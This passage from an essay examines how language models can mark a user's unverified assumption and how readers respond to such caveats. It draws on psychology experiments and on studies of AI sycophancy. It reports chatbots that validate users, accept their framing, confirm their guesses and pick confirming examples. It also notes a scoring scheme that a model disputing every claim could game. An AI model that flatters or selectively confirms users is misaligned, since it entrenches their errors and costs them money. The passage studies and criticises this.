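Some examples should continue for several turns. In one, the manager objects to the caveat without giving a reason, and the model should keep it. In another, the manager reports that customers on fixed contracts left just as often, and the model should withdraw the price explanation and build a new list. Stengel-Eskin's results suggest including equal numbers of objections with and without evidence.

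Judges could score each requirement separately from 0 to 1. They could score the reasoning by comparing the list with one written after the survey, and the status mark by reading only the reply. To score changes of status, they could check the mark after an unsupported objection and after a relevant finding.

Training on the average of the scores can favour a model that never answers the question. A model that disputes every claim might score 0 for reasoning and 1 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.67. A model that is still learning to suppose a claim is true might score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, for an average of 0.63. Multiplying the scores avoids this problem, because the first model then gets 0 and the second about 0.25.

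The examples should cover many different claims. When Sutradhar and Roger trained on 40 facts, increasing the number of documents per fact from 100 to 500 only raised their measure on unseen facts from 28% to 32%. Adding new facts kept helping, up to 10,000 facts. A thousand claims about medicine, history, software and business would probably teach the model more than a thousand versions of the manager's message.

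The data should also contain many ordinary requests that need no mark, including some that rest on well-known truths. Otherwise the model may learn to add "if that is right" to everything. Different people should write the messages and rate the replies, given the conjecture that raters favour replies that share their own mistakes.

After training, the developer would need to test the model on subjects and phrasings that were not in the data. The developer would also need to ask it directly about the claims it had practised supposing, in new conversations where those claims had not already come up. If the model had practised supposing that price rises usually drive customers away, and it now says so when asked, it has started to present the supposition as fact.

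## Does marking a hypothesis help the user?

Even if a well-trained model marks the price explanation as unverified in every reply, the manager could still become more convinced over the afternoon that price drove the customers away. The rest of each reply works out what would follow if the explanation were true, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that this kind of exercise can make a claim seem more likely.

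### Explaining a possibility makes it seem likelier

In 1977, the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. According to *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995), people who had explained an event thought the patient was more likely to do it, even though they knew the event was hypothetical.

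Hirt and Markman found the same effect in 115 baseball fans in the spring of 1993. The fans read statistics and short analyses of the seven teams in one division. Hirt and Markman then told them that "we don't know at the present time which team will win", and asked some of the fans to imagine that the Montreal Expos had finished first and to write down evidence that might explain it. Some of these fans then did the same for a second team. Finally, everyone estimated the chance that the Expos would win.

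| What the fans explained | Average estimate that the Expos would win |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| A win for the Expos | 68.6% |
| The Expos, then the Cardinals | 45.3% |
| The Expos, then the Cubs | 51.4% |
| The Expos, then another team of their choice | 45.1% |
| The Expos, then the Marlins | 64.5% |

Explaining an Expos win raised the estimate by about 23 percentage points. The instructions marked the win as hypothetical about as plainly as possible, so a clear mark doesn't prevent the effect. We can't tell whether the mark reduced the effect, because the experiment had no group that explained a win without it.

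A shift of this size could change the manager's decision. On the earlier figures, the £20,000 campaign is worth running only if the chance that price was the cause is above 57%. At 46%, the campaign would lose about £3,100 on average, and at 69% it would gain about £3,300. A manager who moved from 46% to 69% just from reading a plan would approve a campaign that the evidence doesn't support.

In a review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a reason for the effect. To explain a possibility, people temporarily assume that it is true and judge how well it fits the evidence. This changes how they search for and interpret evidence, in ways that favor that possibility over others. Koehler concluded that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it. If he is right, the effect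 comes from supposing itself, and better wording can't remove it entirely.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, instead attributed the effect of imagining an outcome to memory. Once people have pictured an outcome, it comes to mind more easily, so it seems more likely. The outcome in Carroll's first experiment, with 97 students, was Jimmy Carter winning the presidential election.

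Later evidence on imagining alone is mixed. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, 22 people rated future events as slightly more plausible when they had imagined them more often (2.93 against 2.60). But in *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies* (Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues, 2026), 187 students each did one of four tasks, and those who repeatedly pictured achieving their own goals did not come to think success more likely. Students probably have settled views about their own goals, and these students only pictured success, whereas the baseball fans gave reasons for it. A chatbot's reply to the manager also gives reasons, so it is more like the baseball task.

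However, the fans wrote their own explanations, while the manager only reads one. According to Tešić and Hahn, research has consistently shown that giving people an explanation also raises their confidence in what it explains. Two studies in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. Reading a model's reasoning from a hypothesis therefore probably raises belief in the hypothesis too. This is an inference, and a reader may treat an answer that openly supposes something more cautiously than one that asserts it.

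### A plausible rival removes the effect

Fans who also explained a win for the Cardinals or the Cubs gave the Expos about the same chance as fans who had explained nothing. Explaining a win for the Marlins made no significant difference. The Marlins were in their first season, and the fans who had explained nothing ranked them last. An alternative apparently has to be plausible to weaken people's belief in the original idea.

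Hirt and Markman had seen the same pattern in an experiment with 307 students, who read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Half of each firefighter's answers to a questionnaire favored risk and half favored caution, so the data contained no link between risk-taking and success. Students who explained why risk-takers might do better then estimated a correlation of 0.65 between risk-taking and success, and those who explained why risk-takers might do worse estimated −0.17. Students who explained two possibilities gave estimates between 0.26 and 0.33, close to the 0.32 from students who had explained nothing.

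The students who considered two possibilities mentioned more of the possible relationships than the others did. They were as confident in their judgements, and they used about as many words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" when they gave their reasons. By contrast, a reply that hedges every sentence adds doubt without giving the manager anything else to consider.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed in *Considering the opposite* that many biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Prompting people to consider them doesn't always have a large effect. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a supplier after seeing a high figure that tended to raise their ratings. A prompt to consider the opposite lowered their stated chance of using the supplier again from 73.5%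 to 68.2%, but did not significantly change their rating of its service. Being influenced by a number is a different bias, though, so this result is only a rough guide to how well giving people a rival explanation would work.

The experiments suggest that a reply to the manager should name a rival cause and briefly say why it might be right, as intelligence analysts do. For example, the model could write, "Late deliveries could also explain this, since complaints about them doubled in March." A general caveat such as "Other factors may have played a part" may work no better than the Marlins did, because it doesn't give the manager a second explanation to picture.

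### How true examples can mislead

The manager might next ask the model to look through the company's records. Suppose the company lost 100 customers, and that 60% of them would have complained about cost if price was the cause, but 20% if late deliveries were. The manager starts with a credence of 0.3 in the price explanation, or odds of 3 to 7. The model reports three customers who complained about cost.

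If the model picked them at random, each complaint is about three times as likely under the price explanation (0.6 / 0.2), so Bayes' rule gives

new odds = 3/7 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81/7,

which is a credence of about 92%. But if the model searched for complaints about cost because the manager had blamed the price rise, it would have found three such customers whichever explanation was right. Even if late deliveries were the cause, there would have been 20 to choose from. The three complaints are then equally probable under both explanations, and the credence should stay at 30%. Every complaint is real, and the manager has still moved from 30% to 92% on no evidence.

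A random sample would have corrected the mistake. If late deliveries were the cause, about two of ten randomly chosen customers would have complained about cost. Each of the other eight would halve the odds on price (0.4 / 0.8), and the manager's credence would fall to about 1.5%.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a general result of this kind. Imagine many managers who all have a credence of 0.3 in the price explanation. In line with that credence, 30% of them tell a chatbot that the cause was price, and 70% say it was late deliveries. The chatbot shows each manager one record, generated as if that manager's guess were true, and the managers update by Bayes' rule.

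| What the manager told the chatbot | Credence in price before | Average credence in price afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It was price | 30% | 41% |
| It was late deliveries | 30% | 25% |
| All managers together | 30% | 30% |

Both groups become more confident in their original guesses, and the average across all managers doesn't move. It can't move towards the truth because the true cause isn't part of the calculation. More records make each manager even more confident. This happens even if the managers have no bias of their own. Their only mistake is to assume that the records reflect why customers left.

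### The experiment with 557 people

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with a version of a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes the original. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was simply that the numbers increased. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule, although 21 eventually found it. People mostly proposed sets that fitted their own idea of the rule. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would try 8-10-12, learn that it followed the rule, and take that as confirmation.

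In the new version, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the sets, and the hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. The 557 participants saw 2-4-6 and then two further sets. After each set, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sets. For someone who guessed "goes up by two", a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess might show 8-10-12, and one instructed to contradict it might show 2-8-14. Both sets follow the true rule.

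| How the chatbot chose its sets | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from sets that followed the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The researchers told another chatbot to praise people's thinking, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as people who used the chatbot with no special instructions, which did no better than the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses.

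The fivefold difference is large and statistically clear, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Their claim that the ordinary and confirming chatbots were equivalent is weaker than it sounds, because they counted any difference in discovery rates of less than about 12 percentage points as equivalent. That is a wide margin when one of the rates is 5.9%. The changes in confidence should also be interpreted with care, because 16.1% of the people who saw random sets never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The task was also only a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake.

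Contradicting people's guesses lowered their confidence, but they did not discover the rule significantly more often than people whose guesses were confirmed (14.1% against 8.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant). People given random sets did better than both groups, perhaps because the sets showed them what the rule allowed and not just that their guess was wrong.

The participants didn't need a status mark, because they had proposed the rule themselves as a guess and had rated three times how likely it was to be right. Their confidence still rose when the examples fitted. They didn't know how the chatbot had chosen its examples, and the word "unverified" wouldn't have given them that information. A better note to the manager would be "I searched for customers who complained about cost, so these three don't show how common such complaints were." Better still, the model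 could draw a random sample of the lost customers and report what everyone in the sample had said.

### What people want from a chatbot

A developer may hesitate to add marks and rival explanations if users only want encouragement. Models giving personal advice behave as if that is all users want. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured what they call social sycophancy, in which a model protects a user's self-image too much, even when no checkable fact is involved. They compared 11 models, including GPT-5, with people who had answered the same requests for advice.

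| Reply to a request for advice | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

The models also left 86% of the assumptions unchallenged in a set of statements from an advice forum, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". People often accept questionable framings too, so it would be odd to expect advice to challenge every one. The combination of the last two rows is more worrying, because a model that accepts the user's premise and then hedges its advice is expressing doubt about the wrong thing. For example, a reply might treat price as the known cause but say only that the manager "might consider" a discount.

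One possible reason is that models misjudge what users want. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe the person behind each message. For questions about personal conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions. The researchers then asked crowdworkers what the asker wanted from questions whose wording hinted at a wish for reassurance. 94% thought the asker mainly wanted reassurance or sympathy when the question was for another person, but only 58% thought so when it was for an AI system, and the rest thought the asker wanted information. For moral dilemmas from Reddit, the figures were 68% and 54%.

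This is a real gap, but it doesn't show that most people want objectivity from a chatbot, since more than half still expected reassurance or sympathy. The two groups also answered different questions: one said what the asker was *seeking*, and the other said what they would *expect* from an AI system, which the researchers acknowledge may differ from what they would prefer. In a further test, people who judged what the writer of a message intended also saw more requests for information and practical help when they believed the message was for an AI.

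The researchers also tried to change the models' behaviour by steering their internal activity. When they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted objectivity, the models became *less* direct, contrary to the researchers' prediction. A developer who simply tells a model that the manager wants an objective answer may therefore get more hedging, without the model clearly marking the price explanation as a hypothesis.

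People's choices can differ from what they say they expect. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme and more certain attitudes. People still rated the agreeable replies as better and were more willing to use those chatbots again. In another 2025 study they cite, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but trusted the chatbot more. If developers train on such ratings, they will wrongly reward agreeable replies.

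These studies compared agreeable chatbots with less agreeable ones. A reply that gives the manager the list they asked for, but marks the manager's claim as an assumption, falls somewhere between the two. Users may well mind it less than a reply that argues with them, but this is a guess.

### What readers do with a caveat

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several studies in which people relied less on a language model when it expressed uncertainty. But relying less helps only when the answer is wrong. The manager should doubt that price was the cause but still trust the reasoning about whom to call if it was, and hedging the whole answer doesn't show which part to doubt.

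Other features of a reply may help readers be more selective. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation was visibly inconsistent. For the manager, the equivalent of a source would be a note beside each statement showing whether it came from the company's records or from the manager's own message. Wording matters too. Among the English and German speakers in *Pushback in a Haystack*, only explicit refutation reliably changed beliefs. That study concerned false claims, but "nobody has checked whether price was the cause" will probably work better than "price may be one of several factors" because it is also explicit.

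A caveat can also show the reader what to check. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, tested something similar on 293 German police officers and trainees. The participants read about a real Dutch murder case in which a court had convicted an innocent man, and gave their initial view. They then received new evidence that the man could have reached the park no earlier than seven minutes before the crime ended. Half listed how this evidence supported their initial view, and the others listed how it contradicted it. Everyone then proposed three next investigative steps and rated the man's guilt.

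Looking for contradictions made no difference to the guilt ratings, but participants who did so proposed more next steps that could prove a theory wrong. The lack of effect on guilt ratings may be partly due to the case materials. In a small pilot, people did not rate the innocent man's guilt clearly higher than that of some unknown person, so the case may not have created much bias to remove. Lenz and colleagues cite a review which concluded that warning investigators about bias is not enough, and that they do better when they consider why a theory might be wrong.

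A proposed test can help the manager even if it leaves them just as convinced that price was the cause. If they run the fixed-contract comparison anyway, the result can change their mind, which the caveat couldn't do.

### Three ways to mark the price explanation

A model could put one mark at the start of its reply, mark each conclusion that depends on the hypothesis, or combine a mark with a test. None of the experiments above compared these designs, so the case for each rests partly on measured results and partly on inference.

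| Design | What researchers measured | What follows for the manager, by inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One mark at the start: "I'm assuming that price was the cause." | People who knew an outcome was hypothetical still thought it likelier after explaining it | The manager knows the claim is unchecked, but may believe it more by the end of the reply |
| A mark on each dependent conclusion: "If price was the cause, offer the old rate." | Conveying uncertainty can reduce reliance on a model | The condition stays attached when someone copies a sentence, but the manager may stop noticing it |
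| A mark with a test: "I'm assuming it was price. If fixed-contract customers left just as often, suspect late deliveries." | Explaining a plausible rival removed the rise in belief, and looking for contradictions changed investigators' next steps | The manager has a second cause in mind and something to do about it |

Marking a hypothesis and suggesting a test for it has the best support, but much of that support is for naming a rival cause, not for the test. The original supposing reply included a test but no rival cause. Mentioning late deliveries as one would take only a few words, and the baseball experiment suggests they could be the most useful words in the caveat. However, the fans wrote out a full explanation of the rival's success, so a brief mention may do less.

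Marking each conclusion protects people who see only part of the reply. A model can limit the repetition by marking only the recommendations that someone is likely to forward or act on. In the manager's case, those are the choice of customers and the discount.

A direct trial could give several hundred managers the same invented company and the same list of customers, with one of the three designs or no mark. Another group would see only the company's data. The researchers would ask everyone how likely it was that price was the cause, immediately and a week later, since Hirt and Markman cite an experiment in which beliefs people formed by explaining them lasted that long. They would also record who paid for the campaign, who ran the comparison first, and what each manager wrote when passing the plan to a colleague. Price should be the actual cause in half of the cases, because otherwise a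 design that merely made managers doubt everything would look best.
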